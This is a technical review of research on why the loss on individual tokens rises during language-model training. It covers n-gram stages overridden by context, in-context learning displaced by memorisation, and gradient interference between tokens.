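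Every feature in the table is significant at p < 0.0001, but with a million tokens almost any effect would be. Context length, for example, explains only 0.2% of the variance. Tokens with more context before them ended with a lower loss, but their loss rose more often during training. This may interest people who use models with long inputs, but the longest context here was 128 tokens, so the pattern can't be assumed to hold for book-length inputs.

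The part-of-speech coefficients measure how much a token's forgettability differs from what the other features predict. Determiners such as "the" have the highest coefficient, about half a bit above the prediction. Symbols, proper nouns and punctuation also score above it, while adverbs and verbs score below it and interjections score lowest. "The" can still rise less than a rare noun, because its frequency predicts a low score and its actual score is only somewhat higher. This is compatible with the finding of Xia and colleagues that flat tokens are mostly prepositions, determiners and punctuation, and with the agreement between seeds that Fehlauer and colleagues found on function words.

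A token's position within a word has a clearer effect. Forgettability is about 0.43 bits higher for the first piece of a multi-token word than for a single-token word, 0.47 bits higher for the last piece and 0.67 bits higher for a middle piece. Final loss on the later pieces is low, since the rest of a word is usually easy to guess once it has begun, as with "lane" after "fast". Forgettability therefore depends partly on the tokenizer, which determines which words are split.

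A year earlier, Xia and colleagues had compared their upward tokens in the OPT models with all the tokens in the validation set, by part of speech and by position in the sequence, and found no obvious pattern. They concluded that the tokens must share some property of language that "might be beyond our comprehension so far".

The two results conflict less than they appear to. Position in the sequence is nearly the same as context length, which adds 0.2 points in Chang and colleagues' regression. Part of speech and position in the word together add only 2.8 points. Effects this small show up in a regression on a million tokens, but not when someone compares the make-up of two groups by eye. Xia and colleagues don't report testing token frequency or n-gram probability, which account for most of what anyone has been able to predict. They also began measuring after a tenth of training, when many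 of the early rises were over.

### Relearned tokens and tokens never learned

Tokens with high forgettability usually also have a high final loss, because every rise pushes the loss up. Only 269 of the million tokens were in both the top 5% for forgettability and the bottom 5% for final loss, compared with the roughly 2,500 expected if the two were unrelated. The models mostly lost and then relearned these tokens. The 32 tokens that the models never learned had few rises but a high final loss.

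Chang and colleagues found another group of tokens that is easy to confuse with forgotten ones. These 122 tokens were in the lowest 1% for 5-gram probability and also seemed to be among the earliest 1% learned. For 89% of them, the loss reached its lowest point within the first 1,000 steps and later rose by more than 2.5 bits. But for 96%, the loss never fell more than 5% (about 0.8 bits) below that of a random guess from the vocabulary. The loss of such a token starts near 15.6 bits, falls to 14.8 at best, and then rises past 17, which is worse than a random guess.

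The models never learned these tokens, so they could not have forgotten them. Their loss rose because the models learned that these continuations are unlikely, which is true in most texts, so better calibration is the best explanation for this group. For the 269 relearned tokens, the rise looks more like a temporary loss of ability. Both groups add to the same forgettability score, so a regression on that score mixes them.

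### The unexplained 73%

The six features leave almost 73% of the variance in forgettability unexplained, and chance accounts for only a small part of that. The correlation of 0.79 between runs means that roughly 79% of the variance in one run's scores is common to all runs and 21% is specific to that run. The regression predicts the average of five runs, and averaging cuts the run-specific variance to a fifth of its size, so about 5% of the variance in the average is due to chance. The remaining 68 points or so repeat from run to run but are not explained by the features.

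The regression is linear even though forgettability can't go below zero, but this probably isn't the cause, because Chang and colleagues gained less than 3 points when they tried interactions between pairs of features. Some of this may be repeatable noise. Forgettability correlates at 0.43 with how much a token's loss fluctuates late in training, and a loss curve that fluctuates in every run will collect small rises in every run without any lasting change.

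More of it probably comes from things the features don't describe. A 5-gram covers only the four preceding tokens, so it misses the earlier "fastlane" that makes "lane" predictable. None of the features describes the competing continuations, although a token can lose probability only to other tokens. The regression also has no measure of bigram or trigram probability, which fall between frequency and 5-gram probability. A token that is common after the previous word but rare after the previous four should first gain probability and then lose it.

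Michaelov and colleagues found that three simple predictors (word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity in meaning between a word and its context) explain up to 98% of the variance in the probabilities that a model gives to different words at one checkpoint. This does not close the gap, because those probabilities range from near certainty to one in many thousands, and the predictors could capture nearly all of that variation while missing a two-bit rise in a particular token's loss. Applying the same predictors, at every n-gram length, to the changes between checkpoints would show how much of the 68 points they can account for.

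## Early frequency and n-gram predictions that context later overrides

An untrained language model gives every token nearly the same probability. It soon learns how common each token is, then which tokens tend to follow the previous one, then which follow the last two or three. Later, it learns how the next token depends on the whole passage. This order could explain why the loss on some tokens rises again. A token that is common overall, or common after the previous token, gets a high probability early in training. If the rest of the passage makes that token unlikely, the model later lowers its probability and the loss rises.

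### Two tokens followed through the stages

Two example passages end in "of". After "She ordered a cup of", the next word is "the", as in "the house blend". After "The cousin she had often spoken of", the next word is "was". The probabilities below are invented but realistic for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

| What the prediction uses | "the", probability | "the", loss | "was", probability | "was", loss |
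|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (uniform guess) | 0.00002 | 15.6 bits | 0.00002 | 15.6 bits |
| Overall frequency | 0.05 | 4.3 bits | 0.01 | 6.6 bits |
| The previous token, "of" | 0.20 | 2.3 bits | 0.001 | 10.0 bits |
| The whole passage | 0.01 | 6.6 bits | 0.5 | 1.0 bits |

"The" is common in English and even more common after "of", so when it follows "cup of", its loss falls as the model learns word frequencies and again as it learns bigrams. Once the model learns that "cup of" usually precedes "tea" or "coffee", the loss rises by 4.3 bits and stays high, which makes "the" a rising token here. "Was" rarely follows "of", so its loss after "of" rises by 3.3 bits when the model learns bigrams. It then falls again, to 1 bit, once the model uses the start of the sentence, which shows that a verb should come next.

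The rise between two stages depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities:

rise = log₂(p_earlier / p_later)

For "the", the ratio is 0.20 / 0.01 = 20, which gives 4.3 bits.

This formula limits how many tokens can have a large rise in loss. If the later probabilities are correct, a token whose loss rises by k bits or more occurs at most 1/2ᵏ as often as the earlier stage predicted. The earlier predictions in each context sum to 1, so these tokens make up at most 1/2ᵏ of the text. Rises of at least 2.5 bits, which Chang and colleagues count as sudden, could therefore affect up to 18% of tokens between two checkpoints even if the later probabilities are all correct. A larger share would mean that some of those probabilities are wrong.

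Real models blend the stages, which changes how much the loss rises. Suppose that at the peak of the bigram stage, a model's prediction is a weighted average, with 30% of the weight on overall frequency, 60% on the previous token and 10% on the whole passage. The loss on "the" is then 2.9 bits and still rises by 3.8 bits afterwards. The loss on "was" is 4.2 bits, lower than its 6.6 bits at the frequency stage, so its rise disappears.

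However, a transformer adds up its components' outputs in a way closer to averaging log-probabilities. With the same weights, that gives "was" a loss of about 8 bits. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 would lower this somewhat, but part of the rise would probably remain. Lasting rises, like the one for "the", therefore follow fairly firmly from the stages, but temporary rises follow only if the model blends its predictions in the right way.

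### Why frequency comes before context

Language models learn overall token frequencies first, then short n-grams, then longer contexts, partly because longer contexts appear less often in the training text. Every token is evidence about overall frequencies, but only the tokens after "of" are evidence about what follows "of", and very few are evidence about what follows "She ordered a cup of".

Image classifiers also rely first on simple statistics of their inputs, such as means and covariances, and use more complicated ones only later in training, as Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) found in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to text in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*. They represent a passage as a long list of zeros and ones, in which a 1 marks the vocabulary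 item at each position. The average of one entry over many passages is then the frequency of a token, and the average of the product of two entries is how often two tokens occur together. They proved that every n-gram frequency corresponds to an average of this kind, and vice versa. Token frequencies are thus the text equivalent of means, and bigram frequencies are the equivalent of covariances.

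They support the order with a Taylor series. For a single input number x with mean μ, it reads

average loss = Σₖ (L⁽ᵏ⁾(μ) / k!) · average of (x − μ)ᵏ

where L⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th derivative of the model's loss. Dividing by k! shrinks the later terms, so in an untrained network the low-order statistics account for most of the loss that training can remove. This makes the order plausible but doesn't prove it, because the argument assumes that the higher derivatives are not very large at the start.

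*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) describes how a very small model moved from bigram to trigram predictions during training. The training sequences used five symbols, and each symbol depended on the two before it. The model's loss first settled on a plateau, where both of its attention heads, the parts that draw on earlier symbols, used only the previous symbol. Later one head shifted to the symbol two positions back. The probabilities differed between sequences, so the model had to estimate them from each sequence as it went along, whereas a language model can store the n-gram statistics of its corpus.

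### The stages in real models

The text models generate early in training shows the first stages. Chang and colleagues had their five models continue 100 prompts at various checkpoints. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the generated tokens were "the", a comma or a period. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of the continuations contained the phrase "of the first", and 71.1% contained it at least twice. These figures overstate how crude the models' predictions were, because the researchers used a sampling setting that makes likely tokens more likely.

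Chang and colleagues also compared the models' losses on their million held-out tokens with the losses of n-gram models built from the training corpus. The correlation with the unigram model peaked at around step 1,000, followed by the correlations with the 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models in that order. But the models were already generating common phrases at step 1,000, so a model begins to learn bigrams before its predictions stop resembling word frequencies.

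Michaelov and colleagues found the same order of peaks in 1,418 checkpoints of Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, two sizes of GPT-2, and matched transformer, Mamba and RWKV models that the team trained. The correlation declined after each peak, and the declines for short n-grams were larger in bigger models. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, found that the correlation with bigram losses in fully trained Pythia models fell with model size, from 0.74 at 70 million parameters to 0.69 at 160 million, 0.65 at 410 million and 0.63 at 1 billion.

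If overridden n-gram predictions cause the rises in loss, larger models should have larger rises. But in larger models, the loss on the rising tokens that Xia and colleagues tracked fell again after rising, which fits "was" better than "the".

N-gram probabilities of different orders are correlated, since a word that is common overall is often common after a given phrase too. In a second experiment, Michaelov and colleagues separated their effects by fitting a regression at every checkpoint. The regression predicted the model's log-probability for a word from the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the context. At first the weight on frequency rose steeply, while the weight on 5-gram probability dipped slightly below zero. Then the frequency weight fell and the 5-gram weight rose sharply, and after that both began to level off. The weight on similarity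 in meaning appeared early and remained throughout training, so n-grams are not the only crude basis for a model's predictions. The results hardly changed when the team counted n-grams in a corpus other than the training corpus.

The often-quoted 98% of variance comes from the point in training when the weight on frequency was highest. At that point the three heuristics explained 86% to 98% of the variance, depending on the model. The share then dropped sharply, especially in the largest Pythia models, though it never fell below half. The heuristics therefore describe a large trained model much less completely than a model that has learned little more than word frequencies.

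The weight on frequency also never reached zero. Michaelov and colleagues interpret this to mean that trained models still give common words more probability than their 5-gram probability warrants. If so, context has not yet overridden some early predictions. Another explanation is that many five-word sequences in a new sentence never occur in the corpus, so the 5-gram estimate is often poor and frequency adds information it lacks. Even a perfect predictor would have a positive weight on frequency in such a regression.

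### Text made only of n-grams

Belrose and colleagues measured directly whether models get worse at n-gram prediction, which correlations over many words don't show. They sampled text from unigram and bigram models of Pythia's training corpus. Each token in the unigram text is drawn independently from the overall token frequencies, while each token in the bigram text depends only on the one before it. The average loss of the Pythia models on both kinds of text fell to a low between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. The first fall and the rise are expected if models learn in stages, because a model that has learned to use wider context does badly on text where that context is irrelevant.

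Every token in this artificial text is like "the" after "She ordered a cup of", in that its immediate neighbours allow it but the passage as a whole doesn't. The experiment therefore shows context overriding early predictions on many tokens at once, but it can't show how common this is in ordinary text, where such tokens are a minority. The loss rose again only on unigram and bigram text. On trigram text it flattened for a while, and on 4-gram text it kept falling.

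The researchers suggest that the second fall happens because the models learn to work out a sequence's statistics from its earlier part. In the 12-billion-parameter model, loss began to decline over the course of a sequence at around the time the second fall began. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

Chang and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule in all five of their runs, so the schedule was one of the causes they could not rule out. Belrose and colleagues also tested this by training Pythia models of 14 and 70 million parameters with a warm-up of 14,300 steps, which didn't consistently change the overall shape of the curves. Different random seeds also made very little difference. The schedule is therefore an unlikely cause of at least this kind of rise.

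Michaelov and colleagues also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Pythia's predictions and those of the n-gram models. They report that, as with the correlations, the models approach the short n-grams and then move away, and the bigger models move further. The agreement is useful because Fehlauer and colleagues' objection to correlations doesn't apply to the divergence.

### The early predictions stay in the model

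When later training overrides an n-gram prediction, the model could either lose that prediction or keep it and outweigh it. Belrose and colleagues speculate that small models lose some of their early n-gram predictions and that large ones have room to keep them.

Chang and Bergen found evidence that models as large as 1 billion parameters retain their early bigram predictions. They trained a mask that switches off most of a model's parameters so that the rest imitate bigram predictions as closely as possible. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, 0.17% of the parameters (excluding the embeddings, which convert tokens into vectors and back) were enough to produce losses that correlate at 0.96 with those of a bigram model. These subnetworks matched bigram predictions most closely around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions had most resembled bigrams. They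 persisted to the end of training but became less compact. The correlation for a subnetwork of 500,000 parameters fell from 0.95 at step 4,000 to 0.92 at the final step.

These subnetworks are weak evidence by themselves, because mask training searches for a subnetwork that predicts bigrams, and Chang and Bergen found fairly good ones even in untrained models, particularly after giving them a trained model's embeddings. Deleting the subnetwork is a better test. When they removed it from a fully trained model, the model's average loss rose drastically and it generated text repeating a single common token. Removing the same number of random parameters, spread over the model in the same way, had almost no effect.

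*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) adds evidence from probes, which are regressions that try to recover a quantity from a model's internal activations. In two models at the end of training, log-frequency was the easiest n-gram statistic to recover, and the part of a bigram or trigram probability that frequency doesn't predict was much harder. A probe can show that this information is present, but not that the model uses it.

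These results suggest that later training adds to the early predictions instead of erasing them. If so, the loss on "the" after "She ordered a cup of" would rise because newly learned components lower its probability by more than the bigram component raises it. Calling this "forgetting" would be misleading, since the model would still retain what it learned about how often "the" follows "of".

### Which rises the stages can explain

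If a model's predictions come close to bigram predictions and later become more accurate, the loss on some tokens has to rise. Determining how many of the rises in real loss curves have this cause is much harder.

Correlations with bigram predictions don't show how many tokens' losses rise. When a model's predictions move away from bigrams, the loss on "was" falls from 10 bits to 1 and the loss on "the" rises from 2.3 bits to 6.6. Both changes lower the correlation, so it can decline sharply even if the loss rises on few tokens. Since the average loss falls during this period, the total decrease in loss must be larger than the total increase.

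Many published rises happen too late in training for overridden frequency and bigram predictions to be their main cause. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model resembled a bigram model most closely before step 2,000 of 143,000, in the first 1.4% of training. On the artificial text that Belrose and colleagues used, the rise was over by about step 1,000. By contrast, Xia and colleagues count rises only after at least a tenth of training, and Lin and colleagues started with a finished model.

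Longer n-grams could still account for some of these later rises. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, trained a 160-million-parameter transformer on simple children's stories and compared its predictions with rules based on up to seven preceding tokens. A rule can use a token, ignore it, or accept any token in its place. For each prediction, Nguyen found the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's. For rules with up to four tokens of context, the average distance to the closest rule fell and later rose. For six and seven tokens, it was still falling at the end of training. The model therefore also overrides n-grams longer than bigrams, at least on simple text that it read four times.

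The loss on nearly all of Chang and colleagues' group of 122 improbable tokens stayed close to that of a uniform guess or above it, so no n-gram stage ever favoured them. They therefore don't show context overriding an early n-gram prediction, even though 89% of them had their lowest loss in the first 1,000 steps, which matches the timing of the unigram stage. Their probability was too low to fall much, whereas "the" had a probability of 0.20.

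The measure of when a model learns a token also makes these tokens look more remarkable than they are. A token counts as learned once its loss has fallen halfway to its minimum, so a token whose loss has only a tiny distance to fall soon counts as learned. The group is hardly larger than chance would produce. It consists of the tokens shared by two sets, each containing 1% of a million tokens, and two unrelated sets of that size would share about 100.

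The same study's best statistical support for overriding is the regression on forgettability, in which tokens with a low 5-gram probability tended to have larger rises in loss. The regression doesn't test overriding precisely, because the size of a rise should depend on the ratio between a token's probability after the previous word and its probability after the previous four words.

### What would show that one rise is an overridden n-gram

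A researcher would first have to show that the model was making an n-gram prediction when the token's loss was lowest. A loss of 2.3 bits on "the" after "of" isn't enough, because a model can reach it in many ways. The model's probabilities for all the other tokens that could follow "of", such as "a" and "his", should also be close to their bigram probabilities. The researcher would then have to predict the size of the rise from corpus counts before looking at the loss curve. This prediction requires n-gram probabilities that sum to 1, and the scores that Michaelov and colleagues used do not.

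The next step would be an intervention. Belrose and colleagues propose that a model uses only simple statistics if changing those statistics changes its behaviour and removing everything more complicated does not. They tested both conditions on image classifiers, but only the second on text.

Both criteria also apply to a single token. At the checkpoint where the loss on "the" is lowest, replacing "She ordered a cup" with other text before "of" should hardly affect the prediction, while replacing "of" should affect it a lot. At the final checkpoint, replacing the earlier text should change the prediction. Averaged over many different passages that end in "of", the model's probability for "the" should return to about 0.20. If it stays near 0.01, wider context did not cause the rise in loss.

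One could also remove many occurrences of "of the" from the corpus and train again. The early dip in the loss on "the" should then be shallower and the later rise smaller.

None of the studies described here ties a rise in an individual token's loss to an overridden n-gram in this way. Belrose and colleagues changed the text and Chang and Bergen changed the model, but both studies measured average loss. Nguyen came closest by matching a rule to every prediction. However, he chose each rule after seeing the prediction, and with 378 rules, some will match by luck. The closest rule agreed with the model's top choice 78% of the time, compared with 57% for a single fixed rule that uses the longest stretch of preceding text found in the training data, up to seven tokens. Nguyen says his rules describe predictions without explaining them.

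Nguyen also found that a model's short-range predictions can in fact get worse. He trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the same stories ten times over, until its loss on new stories rose. Its loss also rose on both new and training stories when it could use only the last few tokens. He concludes that the model had memorised long passages at the expense of short-range statistics. In such a model, the probability of "the" after "of" could drift away from 0.20 regardless of the earlier text, so replacing that text would not restore it. The same replacement test can therefore distinguish an n-gram prediction that context overrides from one that the model has lost.

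## Experiments in which one learned strategy displaces another

Nguyen's larger model got worse at some short-range prediction as it memorised long passages. Several groups have studied similar trade-offs in small models trained on artificial tasks. Because the researchers design the task, they know each strategy that gives the right answer and can write test items on which only one of them works.

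Suppose a novel says that the capital of France is Lyon, and the phrase "the capital of France is" appears again a page later. A model can predict "Lyon" from the earlier sentence, or "Paris" from what it learned in training. Researchers call the first in-context learning, because the prediction is based on examples in the text at hand, and the second in-weights learning, because it is based on associations stored in the model's weights. The two usually agree, since most texts put the capital in Paris. A model can therefore come to rely more on stored associations while its average loss falls, and its loss will rise only on tokens like "Lyon".

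### In-context learning that fades

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers on images of handwritten characters. Each sequence had eight images, each followed by a numerical label, and then a ninth image whose label the model had to predict. Three of the eight images showed the same character as the ninth, so the model could copy their label. Each of the 1,600 characters also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the labels instead.

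Two kinds of test sequence distinguish these strategies. In one, the characters are labelled 0 or 1 at random in each new sequence, so only the context helps and guessing is right half the time. In the other, the ninth character doesn't appear among the first eight, so only memory helps.

Singh and colleagues trained for up to 50 million steps, whereas an earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000, before in-context accuracy peaked. In-context accuracy peaked and then slowly disappeared, while training loss kept falling and accuracy on the memory test rose slowly. Deeper models didn't reliably keep the ability for longer, but widening the model or increasing the number of characters slowed its decline. When they replaced the images with token embeddings from the LLaMa language models, in-context learning didn't always appear, but when it did, it faded sooner.

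L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights to the loss, kept in-context accuracy from declining for as long as the team trained, and in-weights learning faded instead. In-context accuracy still declined if the penalty was too strong. Singh and colleagues infer that copying from the context needs smaller weights than storing labels does. Penalising the feed-forward layers, where earlier work had located stored facts, or the image encoder helped, but penalising only the attention layers did not.

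These results measure accuracy, not loss. When a model picks the wrong one of two labels, it has given the right label a probability below one half, so its loss on that item is more than 1 bit. If accuracy drops to 50%, the loss on many test items has therefore almost certainly risen.

### Two strategies that share a circuit

The follow-up plots the loss directly, and it falls and then rises on the in-context test. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, used a two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers, 12,800 characters, and sequences of only two labelled images and a query. They also added tests that tell apart more strategies. Suppose character A always has the label 24 in training, character B always has 25, and the query is A:

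| Sequence | Context | Answer from the context | Answer from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A 24, B 25 | 24 | 24 |
| In-context test | A 0, B 1 | 0 | 24, which is not in the context |
| Flipped test | A 25, B 24 | 25 | 24 |
| Label-only test | C 24, D 78 | None | 24 |
| Memory test | C 61, D 78 | None | 24, which is not in the context |

The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences. On the flipped test, the model at first mostly gave the answer from the context, but in the end it always gave the one from training. By 20 million sequences, each image had been the query only about 80 times on average, so the change did not need a huge number of repetitions.

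In the strategy that took over, the model used the context as a short list of possible labels and its memory to choose between them. On the memory test, it found the right label among 12,800 in only 0.08% of cases. But when the right label was in the context next to the wrong character, the model chose it over the other label 98.7% of the time.

Both strategies use the same parts of the model. For in-context learning, attention heads in the first layer attach information about each image to the label after it, and heads in the second layer find the label whose image matches the query and copy it. Later in training, the first-layer heads attend to the label itself, while the second layer still finds a label and copies it. When Singh and colleagues replaced each checkpoint's second-layer weights with those from the end of training, its behaviour hardly changed, except in the earliest phase.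 Freezing the first layer partway through training stopped the shift between strategies at that point.

Sharing a layer with the strategy that later displaced it also helped in-context learning to appear. On data that only in-context learning could solve, the model was stuck at a high loss for a long time, but it learned quickly when given the finished second layer from the ordinary run.

The paper reduces this to a small mathematical model:

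L = (ℓ₁ + μ) · ℓ₂ + α‖a‖²‖d‖²

Here ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ measure how far the in-context strategy and the later strategy are from complete. Only the in-context strategy uses a, and only the later strategy uses d. The last term penalises having both a and d at once. Because d has eight times as many numbers as a, it develops more slowly, so a grows first and ℓ₁ falls. But if μ is above zero, the loss can reach zero only through ℓ₂, so d eventually grows, a shrinks back to zero, and ℓ₁ rises again. If μ is zero, the in-context strategy stays.

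In the real task, μ stands for whatever makes in-context learning slightly worse in the long run. Singh and colleagues suspected the cause was having to match two different drawings of the same character. When they made the matching image in the context identical to the query, in-context learning persisted. It also persisted in the larger models of the 2023 study, although the comparison run there had not fully lost it either.

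This makes the result harder to apply to text, where a repeated word is usually an exact copy. The two-layer result also depends on the experiment's design. In-context learning never appeared with two other ways of encoding position, and it faded and then came back with feed-forward layers and fewer images per character.

### A trade-off between accuracy and complexity

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) found a similar exchange in a task without labels to memorise. Its 2.65-million-parameter transformers saw up to 16 examples, each with eight input numbers and an output equal to a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. The model had to predict the output for each new input without being given the weights, which came from a fixed set of M possibilities.

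A model can estimate the weights from the examples by ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any formula. Or it can memorise the M formulas used in training and average them according to how well each fits the examples, which is more accurate on those formulas and less accurate on all others. Carroll and colleagues trained models with different values of M for 150,000 steps each and measured their squared error on new formulas.

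| Formulas in training (M) | Step with the lowest error on new formulas | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | Error rose to the level of memorisation |
| 64 | 9,200 | Error rose to the level of memorisation |
| 128 | 14,700 | Error rose to the level of memorisation |
| 256 | 29,700 | Error rose part of the way |
| 362 | 28,300 | The model stayed close to ridge regression |

The researchers didn't try to stop the change within a run. What preserved the general method was a larger variety of formulas.

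Their explanation comes from a theory of Bayesian inference, in which the solution with the lowest value of this quantity is favoured after n training samples:

n · loss + λ · log n

λ measures a solution's complexity and roughly counts the parameters it effectively uses. Since n grows faster than log n, complexity matters most early and loss matters most later. Suppose ridge regression has a loss 0.01 higher than memorisation but a λ that is 20 lower. The theory then favours ridge regression up to about 20,000 samples and memorisation after that. If the difference in loss is only 0.005, the switch comes at about 43,000.

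The measurements partly support this. As M grew, the gap in loss between the two methods shrank, and the estimated complexity of the memorising models rose past that of ridge regression at around the value of M where the exchange began. But the theory predicts that memorisation will eventually take over for every M, and with 362 or more formulas it never did. Carroll and colleagues consider whether the models were trained too briefly, were too small, or lost flexibility late in training, but leave the question open. They also point out that the theory describes Bayesian inference, whereas they trained their models with gradient descent.

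### Evidence from models trained on natural text

Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, tested whether in-context learning fades in BERT, a model that fills in masked words, using checkpoints from three training runs on books and Wikipedia. Their test sentences had the form "The dog is happy", but with random vectors replacing the embeddings of the noun and adjective, so that only position showed which was the noun. Early in training, a probe of the model's seventh layer could tell the noun from the adjective, but its accuracy had dropped to chance by the end.

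They also tested the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on syllogisms of the form "all X are Y, all Y are Z, therefore all X are", which Z completes. The score compares the probabilities the model assigns to Z and Y. When X, Y and Z were ordinary letters, the model became nearly perfect. When X was a token with a random embedding, the score rose early in training and then fell below chance.

This second result is weaker evidence for a switch to stored associations. A model that finds the earlier X and copies what followed it would also give the wrong answer, Y, because Y follows X in the first premise. A score well below chance may therefore mean that one way of using the context displaced another.

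Anand and colleagues found that L2 regularisation didn't preserve the ability to handle unseen words from context in small models they trained themselves. Resetting all the token embeddings every 1,000 steps preserved it, but also kept the models from storing anything about particular words. Stopping the resets partway through training led the models to use memory for common words and context for rare and unseen ones. The researchers also trained the finished GPT-2 large for another 2,000 steps, replacing about 10% of tokens with random embeddings. Its syllogism score with an unseen token rose from 2% to 92.7%, while its score with ordinary letters fell from 93.3% to 92.3%.

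The small models may fail on random vectors for a simpler reason. The trained embeddings moved far from their random starting values, so a random vector became a more unusual input as training went on. Nearly every token in held-out text has a trained embedding, so these tests have limited implications for ordinary loss curves. Rare tokens are the most likely exception, because when word frequencies were very uneven, the small models also failed on the rarest words they had trained on.

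### Where the explanations disagree

All these accounts assume that the lasting strategy eventually fits the training data better. They differ on why another strategy comes first and why it doesn't last. The 2023 study by Singh and colleagues suggests that the strategies compete for space in the model, and the 2025 study narrows that competition to the first layer. Carroll and colleagues' explanation doesn't require competition for space, only a simple solution and a more accurate but more complicated one. In Chan, Chen and colleagues' 2024 model, as Carroll and colleagues summarise it, in-context learning is more accurate on rare classes at first but loses its lead after training on enough examples of a class.

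Experiments with regularisation don't settle whether in-context learning is the simpler solution. L2 regularisation helped preserve in-context learning in the 2023 work, which fits that idea, but it didn't help with unseen tokens in the experiments of Anand and colleagues. Carroll and colleagues also describe a model by A. Nguyen and Reddy in which regularisation aimed at the copying circuit makes in-context learning fade. That is compatible with the 2023 finding that the effect depends on which weights are penalised.

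*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) proposes instead that the model is moving toward the memorising solution throughout training, and that the general solution is an incomplete version of it. The general solution would then fade because underfitting ends, with no second strategy involved. One experiment by Singh and colleagues is hard to reconcile with this, at least in their task. When they prevented first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, in-context learning never appeared, but the later strategy still developed at almost the usual time.

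*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reproduced the early rise and gradual decline of in-context learning on the handwritten characters, averaged over four seeds. Adding layers during training, or running the same layers repeatedly, made models rely more on the context. *Contrast Matters* (2026) studied fine-tuning in which each training item comes with other examples as context. When those examples were chosen at random, the models' use of them declined steadily.

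### From constructed tests to ordinary tokens

The experiments show that the loss on some tokens can rise permanently because a model has changed how it predicts, even as its training loss falls. They don't show how many tokens in ordinary text this affects. Both strategies give the right answer on the character sequences used for training, so the switch doesn't raise the loss there. The loss rises on sequences built to make one strategy fail, such as those with labels 0 and 1. The closest match in real text is a passage that contradicts what is usually true, like the novel with its capital in Lyon, and nobody has counted how often such tokens occur.

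Singh and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody had documented in-context learning fading in large language models, and suggested that the large vocabulary and uneven word frequencies of language might delay the fading. In their experiments, moderately uneven frequencies postponed the peak of in-context learning and slowed its decline.

Timing favours this explanation. Models override frequency and bigram predictions very early, whereas in-context learning in the 2023 experiments peaked only after 500,000 steps, so a change of strategy could explain rises late in training. "Lane" in Chang and colleagues' fastlane passage would be a good token to test. If fading in-context learning raised its loss, deleting the earlier "fastlane" should affect the prediction of "lane" less after the rise than before it.

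## Opposed gradients: improving some tokens at the expense of others

A change in the model's strategy can take hundreds of thousands of training steps to raise the loss on a token. But nearly every single step raises the loss on some tokens while lowering it on others, because the model predicts all of them with the same weights. Some researchers think this interference slows training after the first few thousand steps.

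### One update, many tokens

A gradient lists, for each of the model's weights, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, moves them in roughly the opposite direction, by an amount that depends on the learning rate. This change is called the update.

Every token has its own gradient, and the optimizer works from their average over a batch. The weights that respond to a colon, for example, affect the prediction after every colon in the corpus. An update that suits most of the batch therefore also changes predictions on tokens for which it is wrong. For a small update, the change in token i's loss is approximately

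Δℓᵢ ≈ Σⱼ Δθⱼ · gᵢⱼ

where Δθⱼ is the change in weight j and gᵢⱼ is the entry for that weight in the token's gradient. This sum is the inner product of the update and the gradient. The token's own gradient points uphill, so its loss rises when the update leans the same way. Since the update runs roughly against the batch gradient, this happens when the token's gradient and the batch gradient point apart.

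Suppose a model has two weights and a batch has two tokens, with gradients (3, −1) and (−2, 1). The average gradient is (0.5, 0), so a learning rate of 0.1 gives the update (−0.05, 0). The first token's loss falls by 0.15, the second's rises by 0.10, and the average loss falls by 0.025. The second weight doesn't change because the two tokens' gradients for it cancel.

### How much of the movement cancels

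In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained six transformers with 14 to 472 million parameters on web text, each for 262,144 steps of about half a million tokens. Every model's loss fell quickly until around step 5,000 and then much more slowly. In the largest model, doubling the number of steps cut the loss by about 15% before this bend and by about 2% after it. The loss curves of the 1- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo models have a similar bend.

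Progress could slow because the losses on individual tokens change less, or because they change as much as before but cancel out. To separate the two, Mircea and colleagues define destructive interference D and the average size of a token's change M:

D = 1 − |Σ Δℓᵢ| / Σ |Δℓᵢ|

M = Σ |Δℓᵢ| / N

|ΔL| = M · (1 − D)

ΔL is the change in the aggregate loss over N tokens. The third line follows from the first two. D is 0 if every token's loss moves in the same direction and 1 if the rises and falls cancel exactly. In the two-token example, D is 0.8 and M is 0.125, which gives the average fall of 0.025.

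They measured D and M on held-out text by comparing each token's loss at step t with its loss at step 2t. Around the bend, M fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which alone would make progress 1.5 times slower. D rose from 0.5 to 0.95, so 1 − D fell from 0.5 to 0.05, which alone would make progress 10 times slower. They conclude that interference, which they call zero-sum learning, is the main reason for the slowdown.

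D also gives the share of the movement that consists of rises. If the falls add up to F and the rises to R, then F − R = (1 − D)(F + R), so

R / (F + R) = D / 2

At D = 0.95, rises therefore make up 47.5% of all movement in loss.

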